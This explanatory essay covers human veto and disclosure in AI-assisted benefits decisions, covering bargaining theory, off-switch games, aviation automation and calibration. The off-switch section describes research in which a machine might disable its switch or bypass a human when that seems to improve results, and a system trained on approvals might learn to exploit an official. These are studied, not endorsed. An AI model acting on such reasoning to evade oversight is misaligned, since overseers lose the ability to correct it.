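The default, which is the outcome after a veto, matters as much as the proposal. If vetoing the £8 cut led to a £3 cut instead of none, the official would accept only cuts between £3 and £5, so the proposer could get no more than £5. Mylovanov studied a setting in which a better-informed agent proposes, a principal can only approve or veto, and no money changes hands. He proved that, under certain conditions, a principal who chooses the default well can achieve any result that another arrangement could achieve.

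The default in his proof is the most extreme decision that the principal would ever want to approve. The threat of this default discourages the agent from asking for more. A benefits office that copied this would make a large cut whenever an official objected to a larger one, so claimants would lose benefits in order to discipline the proposer.

#### Menus

A proposer who doesn't know the official's ideal risks having her reject his offer. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, worked out what he should do if he can offer a menu from which she picks one option or none. They proved that he does best to offer every amount from £0 to £10 if lower ideals are more likely than higher ones throughout that range. She then gets her ideal whenever it lies in the range, even though he chooses what to offer.

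If a proposer removes the options between £2 and £6, an official whose ideal is £3 settles for £2, while one whose ideal is £5 moves up to £6. If low ideals are more common, the proposer loses more often than he gains. Removing the options also widens the spread of outcomes, so a sufficiently risk-averse proposer offers the whole range even if high ideals are somewhat more common.

In other circumstances he does best to offer only £10, for example if every pound short of £10 matters equally to him and higher ideals are more likely than lower ones. Between these cases, the best menu often runs from some minimum up to £10. Kartik and colleagues showed that, under reasonable conditions, such a menu can leave both sides better off than a single proposal.

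They also found that the proposer gives the official less choice when she is more likely to agree with him. This reverses the usual advice to give more discretion to people who share one's aims. The proposer here offers choice only because he fears a veto, and he fears it less from someone who probably agrees with him. An official therefore can't count on getting a useful menu of options, so a contract meant to give her one should require it.

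#### A proposer who also controls the information

The official may not know what cut is right until she has seen the evidence, and the proposer may control what she sees. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) adds this to the model. There, the official accepts a proposal if it is at most twice her expected ideal cut.

Suppose the right change is equally likely to be anything from a £10 increase to a £10 cut. If the person with the veto sees no evidence, the average is zero and she rejects every cut. If she sees all the evidence, the proposer's best single offer is a cut of about £6.67. She accepts it when the right cut is at least half that amount, which happens in a third of cases.

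The proposer can do better by telling her only whether the right change is above or below an increase of £3.33. When it is below, the right change averages a cut of £3.33, so she accepts a cut of £6.67. That happens in two-thirds of cases, twice as often as she would accept the same cut with all the evidence, and in some of those cases the claimant should have received an increase. The message is true each time, but it groups claimants who deserved slightly more money with others who deserved much less.

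Kim and colleagues found that the proposer gains most from persuasion when the two sides initially expect to disagree a lot. If the official is sure that some cut is right, the proposer does best by telling her nothing more. These results assume that he can design any test of the evidence and that her losses grow with the square of the outcome's distance from her ideal. The general danger is easier to find in practice. Someone who summarizes a file as "evidence supports a cut" also controls what the official sees, so she needs access to the file as well.

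#### Proposals that come back

A proposer also learns from a veto. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) studies a proposer who can try again after each rejection. In some equilibria, he keeps improving his offer until the official who holds the veto gets what she wants.

In other cases, the proposer starts low. Suppose he knows that the official's ideal cut is either £4 or £6, and thinks £6 much more likely. He first proposes a cut of about £2. An official with an ideal of £4 accepts because she expects a worse offer next. An official with an ideal of £6 refuses, which reveals her ideal, and he then proposes £10 and doesn't change his offer again. She accepts, since £10 is closer to £6 than £0 is. If software can resubmit a proposal after a veto, the contract has to limit how often it does so and require it to show the earlier rejection.

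#### An AI system need not have aims

A legislature or a lobby group chooses proposals to further its aims, but an AI system doesn't necessarily do so. A benefits model trained to reproduce past decisions doesn't account for the fact that the official would accept £8. If its training leads it to propose £10, she vetoes the proposal. The strategic part of the theory doesn't hold in that case.

She can only compare each proposal with the default, so she will let through any cut of up to £8, whether or not strategy produced it. The aims can also come from people. A manager who needs to save money can choose the settings, and a developer can choose the summary on the screen.

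Training on the official's responses could bring the strategy back. If the developer rewards a system only when she accepts, its proposals should drift towards £4, where she is least likely to object. If the developer rewards both acceptance and savings, they could drift towards £8 even if nobody intended to exploit her. This is an inference from the model, not an experimental finding, but it is a good reason to check what a system learns from approvals.

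The simplest protection is to let the official enter any lawful amount. A menu of £7, £8 and £9 would leave out the amount she wants. Wider choice also lets her make more mistakes of her own, so it improves decisions only if her changes meet the break-even condition for review.

### When a machine gains from accepting a veto

So far the machine has had no way to prevent a veto, but an AI agent with access to its own settings might have one. Disabling its off switch could help it finish almost any task. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would have a reason to leave the switch enabled.

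In their game, a robot considers an action worth *U* to a human. The robot wants whatever is best for her but is unsure what *U* is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it. Switching off is worth 0. If she always judges correctly, the gain from waiting is

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E means the average over the robot's uncertainty. The first term is what she gets if she allows only good actions. The second is what the robot can achieve without her, by acting if the average is positive and switching off if it isn't.

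A robot is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1. If the robot instead waits for a human who judges perfectly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, which raises the expected value by 6, to 7. Waiting for her can never do worse than acting alone, however confident the robot is, because she intervenes only when that improves the result.

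Suppose she stops only 10% of bad actions and also stops 5% of good ones. The good actions that go ahead contribute 0.7 × 0.95 × 10 = 6.65, and the bad ones subtract 0.3 × 0.9 × 20 = 5.4. The total is 1.25, so waiting gains only 0.25. If she stopped 10% of the good actions as well, waiting would lose 0.1, and a robot that cared only about her interests would do better to ignore her. This is the same break-even condition, with each mistake weighted by the loss it causes.

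Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no other passengers. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because it has little uncertainty about its task and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. The same reasoning would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

They also derived a formula for a human who makes more mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

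σ² × *s* − |μ| × *c*.

Here *s* measures how strongly her approval depends on the action's real value, averaged over the robot's belief, and *c* is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the robot's expected loss if she overruled it at random with probability *c*. Her veto is worth having only if *s* multiplied by the robot's uncertainty is greater than that loss.

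This suggests that designers should build machines that are uncertain about their goals, because overconfident machines are hard to correct. The uncertainty should not exceed what the evidence justifies, because an underconfident machine achieves little. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the argument has limits. In the game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself. The game also assumes that the robot already has her interests as its goal, which is a large part of what engineers are still trying to achieve.

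#### Humans who know less than the machine

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. In its main example, an assistant has obtained code to delete some files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

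| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks but cannot tell the human which code it has, the human's best rule is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best policy therefore sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational human, even though the human and the assistant have the same goal.

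The assistant can fix this problem if it can tell her which code it has. She can then allow only the two good combinations, which raises the average to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues proved more generally that when one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. But if the human gets only somewhat more information, or the two can exchange only a limited message, the best policy can have the assistant defer to her less often.

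*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) keeps the guarantee that an uncertain machine should defer to a rational human, but also models a human whose view of each outcome is distorted by random noise. *The Oversight Game* (2025) lets the machine choose whether to act or ask, and the human choose whether to trust or oversee it. The original off-switch game is the special case in which the human always oversees and can only permit the action or shut the machine down. In the newer game, the machine's reason to defer comes from the rewards it learns rather than from built-in doubt about what the human wants.

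*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds payoff penalties for asking and for overseeing. In one case, a machine that asks about both good and bad proposals makes the outcome worse, because the human cannot tell them apart and stops both. Asking about everything can therefore weaken a veto even before people tire of permission prompts. These results all concern idealised players and do not measure how real reviewers or current AI systems behave.

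### The cost of saying no

The original off-switch results depend on there being no penalty for consulting the human. In the example above, a perfect judge is worth 6, so a penalty of 0.5 per consultation hardly matters. The weak reviewer is worth only 0.25, so the same penalty makes consulting her a net loss.

In an office, often only rejecting a recommendation takes extra work. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend actions in immigration enforcement. The campaign group Privacy International obtained the tool's training manuals through freedom of information requests and publicised them in 2024. According to the manuals, officials have to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, but not why they accepted one. The Home Office has said that a person remains responsible for each decision. The manuals are evidence of how the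 tool was designed, but they do not establish how many bad recommendations officials accepted because of that design.

The benefits official who overturned 94 recommendations a month would spend almost 16 hours explaining those reversals at ten minutes each, about a tenth of her working month. If her manager measures her by cases closed, each explanation also makes her look slower. She might still reject a recommendation that is plainly wrong, but she has a reason to let a doubtful one through.

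Asking officials why they overrode a model helps the next official understand the file, helps the developer find faults and may discourage careless overrides. Where most overrides are mistakes, as they were for most of the bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied, making overrides somewhat harder could improve decisions. But an office that asks for reasons only when someone disagrees with the model assumes that the model is usually right in the cases where someone doubts it. The office could also ask for a short reason when officials accept the model's recommendation, either every time or for a random sample, and then compare how often each kind of decision turns out to be wrong.

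A veto also causes delay, which often affects somebody other than the person using it. When an official stops a grant to check an address, the claimant waits for his money, so the official may be reluctant to use the veto even when she has good grounds. A contract can reduce the problem by allowing a provisional payment during the check, or by assigning stopped cases to a colleague with time set aside for them.

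A veto also loses value as the action proceeds. By the time the official objects, the office may have sent the letter, stopped the payment and told the landlord. She can reverse the decision, but not the landlord's response to it. In the numerical example, suppose half of the loss of 20 has already happened when a perfect judge steps in. She can then prevent only 10 of the loss in each bad case, and the gain from waiting for her falls from 6 to 3. The remedy is to delay the steps that are hardest to undo until the time for objections has passed. The Patriot crews had a command to abort a missile in flight, but a pause before launch is a better safeguard.

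### When the machine's instruction comes first

Civil aviation has a rule that gives an automated system priority over a human controller. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system (TCAS) that tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. If another aircraft comes dangerously close, TCAS issues an advisory to climb or descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. The International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common rules for civil flight, requires pilots to follow the advisory even if an air traffic controller instructs otherwise, unless following it would endanger the aircraft.

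The reason is that when both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. A pilot who obeys the controller instead may cause a collision that the coordinated manoeuvres would have prevented.

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev crew over Überlingen in southern Germany received conflicting instructions from a controller and the aircraft's collision-avoidance system. The controller, who was working alone, noticed late that the Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were converging, and told the Tupolev to descend. The Tupolev's collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb, while the Boeing's issued one to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed its system, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. The controller did not know about the systems' instructions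 when he gave his own. The rules at the time left room for doubt about which instruction took priority, and were later revised to make this explicit.

The rule suits a narrow task in which the machine has more recent information than the controller, nobody has time to compare the two, and each crew's safety depends on the other crew following its own machine's instructions. The last two conditions don't hold in a benefits office, where officials have days to decide a claim and no second system depends on them following the first.

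## Telling people that a model was involved

The controller at Überlingen did not know what instructions the two aircraft's collision-avoidance systems were giving their crews. A decision contract has to specify who learns what about the machine's part in a decision, and three groups need different information.

The affected person needs to know that a model was involved, what it did and how to contest the result. The reviewer needs to know which parts of the file a model wrote, ranked or left out. A court, auditor or appeal body needs to know which version of the model ran, its inputs and outputs, and what the official changed, because it may review the case a year later, after the supplier has replaced the model.

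The sentence "We used AI in handling your claim" is of little use because the claimant can't argue with it, the official already knew it, and a court can't check anything against it.

### What "AI was used" leaves out

Suppose the benefits office stops using the model for recommendations and uses it only to prepare files. A claimant sends 40 pages, which the model condenses into one. The summary includes his missed appointment but omits the hospital letter explaining it. The official reads the summary, sees an unexplained absence and refuses the claim. The model made no recommendation and the official made up her own mind, but she would probably have decided differently if she had read the letter.

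Ranking can have a similar effect. If the model sorts the month's 1,000 claims and the officials get through only 700, the people at the bottom wait. If the office is sharing out a fixed fund, they may get nothing, although nobody refused them. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a model for humanitarian aid that ranks households into a queue for people to review, but is not allowed to reject anyone. That rule prevents automatic refusals, but when aid runs out before the end of the queue, a low rank has much the same effect as a refusal. Nowak trained the model only on an invented population, although he compared its household scores with data from four real surveys. He also cites a programme in Togo that used mobile-phone data to rank households and find the poorest, and left out 53% of the eligible households in its rural evaluation.

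The choice of what to measure comes before the final decision. Ji (2026) points out in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that AI systems often exercise authority before that decision, for instance when they turn need into a predicted cost or merit into a score. An official who is free to depart from the score may still think about the claim in its terms.

A better notice to the man with the missing letter would tell him that a program had summarised his 40 pages for the official, and would include the summary so that he could quickly see what was missing. Patients have also asked for this kind of detail. In focus groups described in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, one participant wanted to know "upfront if this is summarizing or interpreting my results".

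The official needs the same information inside the file. The software can mark the passages that a model wrote, link each to its source page, and list the documents that the summary doesn't draw on. The list matters most, because she can question a false statement in the summary but can't tell from the summary alone what it leaves out.

### An automated function that pilots did not know about

The Boeing 737 MAX carried software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on one sensor at a time. False sensor readings triggered it repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

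Boeing left its MCAS software out of the Lion Air pilots' manuals and training. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in its 2019 final report that this made it harder for crews to respond properly. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in 2020 that Boeing had concealed the existence of MCAS from pilots. In a 2021 agreement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the aviation regulator about MCAS.

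Boeing had a financial reason to keep quiet. It marketed the aircraft as one that pilots of older 737s could fly without simulator training, and according to the House committee, it had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed that training. A prominent new flight-control function would have put that selling point at risk.

The two crashes make a strong but incomplete case for disclosure. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely after cutting power to the stabiliser motor, also without knowing about MCAS. By the time of the Ethiopian Airlines crash, Boeing and the regulator had told airlines how to stop the software. The Ethiopian crew did cut the power, but they couldn't move the stabiliser by hand. Power to the motor later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose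 down again. Knowing about the software would have improved the Lion Air crew's chances, but pilots also need a way to act on what they know.

An official who doesn't know that her software drops documents is in a similar position to the Lion Air pilots. She sees a file with no medical certificate and looks for the cause in the wrong place, probably assuming that the claimant never sent one.

### A record that someone can check

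An explanation can also be wrong. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score. According to the Vienna court that heard her case, that score showed very good credit standing, while the assessment used against her had found the opposite. She could hardly have discovered why from the explanation alone, because someone had to compare it with what the system had done.

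That comparison depends on records made when the decision was made. If a claimant appeals in June against a refusal from March, and the supplier updated the model in April, running the claim again tests the wrong model. A generative model may also produce a different summary of the same file on a second run. The benefits office therefore has to store the output itself, along with the model's version, the documents it received and any instructions from staff or the supplier. It also has to store the official's changes separately from the model's draft. If the official corrects the summary and the software overwrites the original, an auditor can't tell which of them introduced a mistake.

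CK's case led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the European Court of Justice's leading ruling on what information people can demand. It concerned Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An expert appointed in Vienna had thought this required disclosing the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and a list of other people's scores over a year so that CK could check her own.

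The European Court of Justice took a different view. It held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, in a form they can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. For a credit profile, it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. The benefits office could, for example, tell a claimant that he would have qualified if he had sent a tenancy agreement. He would then know what to send or dispute, but not whether it was reasonable to require the agreement.

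The company had also claimed trade secrecy. The judges held that the company must give any material it considers secret to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a general rule that trade secrets override the right of access. Under the ruling, the affected person gets an explanation she can follow, and the court can examine the formula.

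### Disclosure duties and their dates

| Rule | When the duty arises | What people must be able to learn | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | A decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects | That such a decision is made, the logic involved, its significance and its expected consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require this unprompted, Article 15 on request | Since 25 May 2018 |
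| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Someone deals directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot | That it is an AI system, unless this is obvious | Since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(11) | A high-risk system listed in Annex III makes decisions about people or assists in making them | That they are subject to the use of the system | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on such a system's output significantly affects someone, who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | On request, the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | Probably from 2 December 2027 |
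| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | A business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making about, for example, a job, a loan or housing | Before use, the purpose, how the technology works, and the rights to opt out and to obtain access. On request, the logic and the outcome | From 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Technology materially influences a consequential decision | Notice of its use and, after an adverse decision, an explanation of its role | From 1 January 2027 |
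| California, AB 3030 | A health-care provider uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about clinical information | That AI generated the message, and how to reach a person | Since 1 January 2025 |

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July postponed them to December 2027 or, for some systems, August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but a claimant probably cannot rely on it any earlier, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk were also postponed. Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024, delayed it, and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect.

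The AI Act would cover a benefits office run by a public authority because, as Nowak notes, Annex III includes systems that evaluate eligibility for essential public assistance. California's rules bind businesses, so they would not apply to the office.

Several of the duties narrow or no longer apply once a person is involved in the process. The GDPR's wording covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an office may argue that it owes no explanation if an official signs every decision (a later section covers when a signature is enough). California's rules don't apply if a person who understands the output reviews it and has authority to change the decision. AB 3030 exempts any message that a licensed provider has read and reviewed.

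These exemptions make sense where the person has exercised judgement, since a doctor who has checked a message and takes responsibility for it has made it her own. But the patient can't tell whether she spent two minutes or two seconds on the draft, and the exemption removes the notice that might have prompted him to ask.

Article 26(11) avoids the problem because, like the Colorado law, it also covers systems that only assist. But it requires little more than a statement that AI was used. The Act also has a gap that affects upstream filtering. Under Article 6, a provider can treat a system as outside the high-risk category if it only performs a preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people. A provider could argue that software that only indexes and condenses files is preparatory. If that argument succeeded, the man whose hospital letter disappeared would have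 no right under the Act to be told about the summary. Article 50 wouldn't help him either, because he never dealt with the software directly.

### How people react to disclosure

Organisations often worry that telling people about AI will make them less trusting, and a fair amount of evidence supports this. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that the research included 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, covering supervisors, professors, analysts, artists and investment funds. Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it mandatory prevented the loss of trust.

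In their 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some participants, chosen at random, learned that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT. The others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 among those who learned about ChatGPT and 2.81 among the others, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations.

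Their explanation is that people find using AI unusual and so doubt the user's commitment and sincerity. The ratings fit that order of events, but the experiment did not vary commitment or sincerity separately, so it can't establish that each step causes the next. A supplementary experiment reproduced the pattern, but the two researchers who reported the original effect ran both experiments, so neither is an independent replication. A dismissal letter is also a sensitive use of AI, and readers might have objected less to its use in a stock report. The letter is still relevant to a benefits office, because a refusal is also bad news.

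#### Patients

A much larger study of patients found a smaller effect. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system in late 2023. Each received three imaginary exchanges with a clinician, about a repeat prescription, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Physicians wrote some of the replies and GPT-3.5 wrote the others. Each reply was labelled as written by a person, labelled as written by AI or left unlabelled. The researchers assigned the labels regardless of who had written the reply, so some were false.

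Patients rated AI-written replies 0.30 points higher than human-written ones on a five-point satisfaction scale. But whoever had written a reply, they rated it 0.13 points lower when the label named AI than when it named a human. Overall, 78% were satisfied with replies labelled as AI and 82% with those labelled as human. Without a label, 81% were satisfied, which suggests that people assume a human author unless told otherwise. The seriousness of the topic made no detectable difference to the effect of the label.

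*Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* cites similar evidence from nine studies by Rubin and colleagues, with 6,282 participants. Participants found identical AI-written replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them. Those studies concerned emotional support, so their results may not apply in a clinic.

#### Exceptions

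Disclosure does not always reduce trust. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine-learning experts rated research summaries as more trustworthy and of higher quality when a label disclosed that a language model had helped. Without a label, they started looking for signs of machine writing instead of judging the content. Many of them also favoured disclosure as a professional norm, so their ratings are a poor guide to how benefit claimants would react. But if the public becomes equally suspicious, failing to disclose may start to reduce trust as well.

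*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) studied news readers and found that only some kinds of disclosure lowered trust. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) reviews experiments that found penalties for news and for credibility but effects in both directions for advertising. All the evidence it reviews comes from American, Dutch and British samples. A disclaimer may also have very little effect. Across 378 ratings of high-stakes advice in *The Transparency Trap* (2026), average trust was 3.94 out of 5, and participants generally found the advice credible whichever disclaimer came with it.

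The experiments suggest that ordinary readers usually trust a person somewhat less for using AI, and that the size of the loss depends heavily on the setting. They measure trust and satisfaction, which are only part of what matters in a benefits office. If 80 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a claimant who becomes a little more suspicious may just be better informed. The experiments didn't test whether a notice leads people with wrong decisions to challenge them, which would be more useful to know.

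### The incentive to stay silent

According to the University of Arizona account, people whose AI use was found out lost even more trust than people who disclosed it, so an office that says nothing to protect its reputation is taking a risk. The size of that risk depends on the chance of discovery. If an office would lose twice as much trust through exposure as through disclosure, silence still loses it less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%. A claimant who reads a refusal letter has almost no means of discovering that a model summarised his file, so the chance in any one case may be very low.

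Organisations can also comply while revealing little. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) describes how academic authors do this by using vague phrases such as "minimal editorial support", or by treating early work with an AI as scaffolding that they later removed. It also argues, without measuring it, that the pressure to under-report is strongest for the most important work. Boeing's silence about MCAS fits that argument, since disclosure threatened a major selling point.

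One response is to make disclosure compulsory. Trust falls under mandatory disclosure too, but a mandate can still work, because its purpose is to remove the advantage of hiding AI use. For that, the penalty for concealment has to outweigh the trust lost by disclosing. Schilke and Reimann make a related point, that a mandate without strong enforcement punishes those who comply. They also expect the loss of trust to shrink as AI use becomes routine, since it depends on the impression that something unusual has happened, though nobody yet knows whether it will.

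A second reply is to disclose what the model did, not just that it was involved, and two experiments with members of the German public support this. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026), 489 people imagined four visits to an eye doctor. They rated their trust in the decision at 5.37 out of 7 when the AI only highlighted features in an image of the retina, and at 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. Their willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between the two cases.

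A second experiment with 570 people repeated this result and also varied when the doctor saw the AI's output. Participants no longer rated the diagnostic system less favourably when the doctor examined the image first. So people reacted to how the doctor used the AI, and describing the procedure could recover some of the trust lost by disclosing only that AI was involved. The benefits office can tell claimants that its officials judge each case before seeing the model's output only if that is true. The participants were also imagining themselves as patients, and people with a real eye disease may react differently.

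Telling people what the model did may also help them find errors. Suppose the office refuses 300 claims a month, 30 of them wrongly, and 10% of those refused normally appeal, whether or not the refusal was right. The office then gets 30 appeals, 3 of them against wrong refusals. A bare statement that AI was used might worry everyone equally and double the appeal rate, producing 60 appeals, 6 of them against wrong refusals. If the letter instead includes the model's summary, people can see when their documents are missing from it. If half of those wrongly refused then appeal, and those rightly refused still appeal at 10%, the office gets 42 appeals, 15 of them against wrong refusals. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an office worried about its workload might prefer the more detailed notice.

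Asking people which wording they like is a poor way to write a disclosure. Cavalier and colleagues had 893 of their respondents rank five disclosures. The most popular, which 33% ranked first, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". The wording is reassuring, but it would be misleading if a model had written the whole message and the doctor had only approved it. It also leaves out what the tools did.

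### Notice without an alternative

A claimant who dislikes a benefits office's use of AI can't go to a rival, as a shopper could. If the notice gives him no way to object, he learns of a process that will go ahead regardless. Ji describes a related danger, an "illusion of opting", in which people appear to have a meaningful choice while their ability to make one weakens. A small example is a box marked "I understand that AI will be used", which a claimant must tick before he can apply.

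Even a bare notice has some value. A lawyer or a claimants' organisation can use it to work out what to ask for, and if many people receive one, a journalist can find out how widely an office uses a model. Cavalier and colleagues also argue that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from, even if knowing makes them less satisfied. This seems right, and it applies at least as strongly to someone whose income depends on the answer. Still, being told about the model helps a person less than being able to change the outcome.

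A right to opt out gives people more, but its value depends on the alternative. If a decision takes a week with the model and three months without it, a claimant who is behind on his rent will accept the model. Decisions made without the model may also be less accurate, so opting out could increase a person's chance of a wrong one. California's rules allow a business to withhold the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. For most claimants, the appeal is probably the better right, provided the reviewer reads the original documents and not the summary that caused the mistake.

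In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) argues that notice, reasons, challenge and redress belong in the same system as technical monitoring. He was responding to a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights and writing in a personal capacity, though he is also a government scientific adviser. The notice in a contract should therefore name who hears objections and the deadline for answering them, because a right to an explanation can take years to enforce. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, but the city authorities declined to enforce the ruling, and she was still in litigation over the explanation when the European judges decided her case in February 2025. Few people could wait that long for a decision about their rent, so an office that plans to stop someone's payments could agree to continue them until it has explained why.

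## Stating how uncertain the system is

An office can describe the model's part in a decision accurately and still leave people guessing how likely the model was to be wrong. Many systems attach a percentage to each output for this purpose. A system is calibrated if these percentages match its results, so that 70% of the recommendations marked "70%" are right. In symbols,

P(correct | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*

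for every value of *p* that the system uses.

The office first has to decide what counts as correct. If it compares recommendations with what officials decided, it measures how well the model agrees with them, including where they were wrong. A better standard is a second decision by experienced staff who read the whole file without seeing the recommendation. That takes time, so most offices could probably do this only for a sample.

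### Why calibration is not enough

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, an analyst sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten of them, and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share correct in bin − average confidence in bin|

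Suppose the benefits model gives 600 recommendations with 99% confidence, of which 96% are right, and 400 with 90% confidence, of which 86% are right. The gaps are 3 and 4 points, and the ECE is their weighted average, 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.034. The result depends on where the analyst draws the bins, and it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Subtracting the share of correct recommendations from the average confidence does, since a positive difference means the model is overconfident.

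A model can have a perfect ECE without helping a reviewer find its errors. If the benefits model assigns 92% confidence to all 1,000 claims and is right on 920, its ECE is zero, but its confidence is the same for the 80 claims it gets wrong as for the others. Another model might assign 98% to 800 claims and 68% to the other 200, with 16 errors in the larger group and 64 in the smaller. It also makes 80 errors and has an ECE of zero. But if the official has time to read 200 files closely, she can choose the ones at 68%, which contain 64 errors, while 200 files picked at random would contain about 16.

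The Brier score does separate these two models. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower is better. The model that always states 92% scores 0.074, and the one that sorts the claims scores 0.059. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what she believes. But it rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a good score doesn't establish that the percentages are right. An office is better off asking for a table of stated and actual rates, with the number of claims at each stated rate.

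#### Subgroups and changed conditions

Calibration is always relative to some way of grouping cases, as *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) sets out formally. The weakest form puts everyone in one group and gives them all the same average rate, while the strongest gives each case its own true probability. A predictor calibrated for several groupings at once is multicalibrated.

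Suppose 100 of the 1,000 claimants are self-employed, and the model gets 35 of their claims wrong because their incomes are irregular, but only 45 of the other 900. A stated accuracy of 92% on every claim is still right for the office as a whole, but it is 27 points too high for the self-employed, and nobody would see this without separating the groups. Small groups are also hard to check. With 100 claims, the measured accuracy of 65% could easily be off by 9 points in either direction, and with 20 claims by about 21.

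Calibration can also fail when the model stays the same and the world changes. If a recession raises the number of self-employed claimants to 300 out of 1,000, and the error rates within each group stay the same, the model makes 140 errors a month and is right 86% of the time, but the screen still shows 92%. A change in the benefit rules could harm calibration more, because it would also change the error rate within each group.

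#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the percentage with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. The office takes past claims that the developer didn't use in training, say 999 of them, and scores the model's error on each. A simple score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right outcome. For 95% coverage, the office takes the 950th-lowest score. If that score is 0.7, the set for a new claim includes every outcome to which the model gives at least 30%. A claim at 80% "refuse" and 20% "grant" gets the set "refuse", and a claim at 60% and 40% gets "grant or refuse".

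If the new claims come from the same mix as the old ones, the sets contain the right outcome at least 95% of the time on average. This holds even if the model is poor, because a poor model produces more sets that contain both outcomes. The guarantee is useful in a contract because it doesn't depend on trusting the developer's account of the model.

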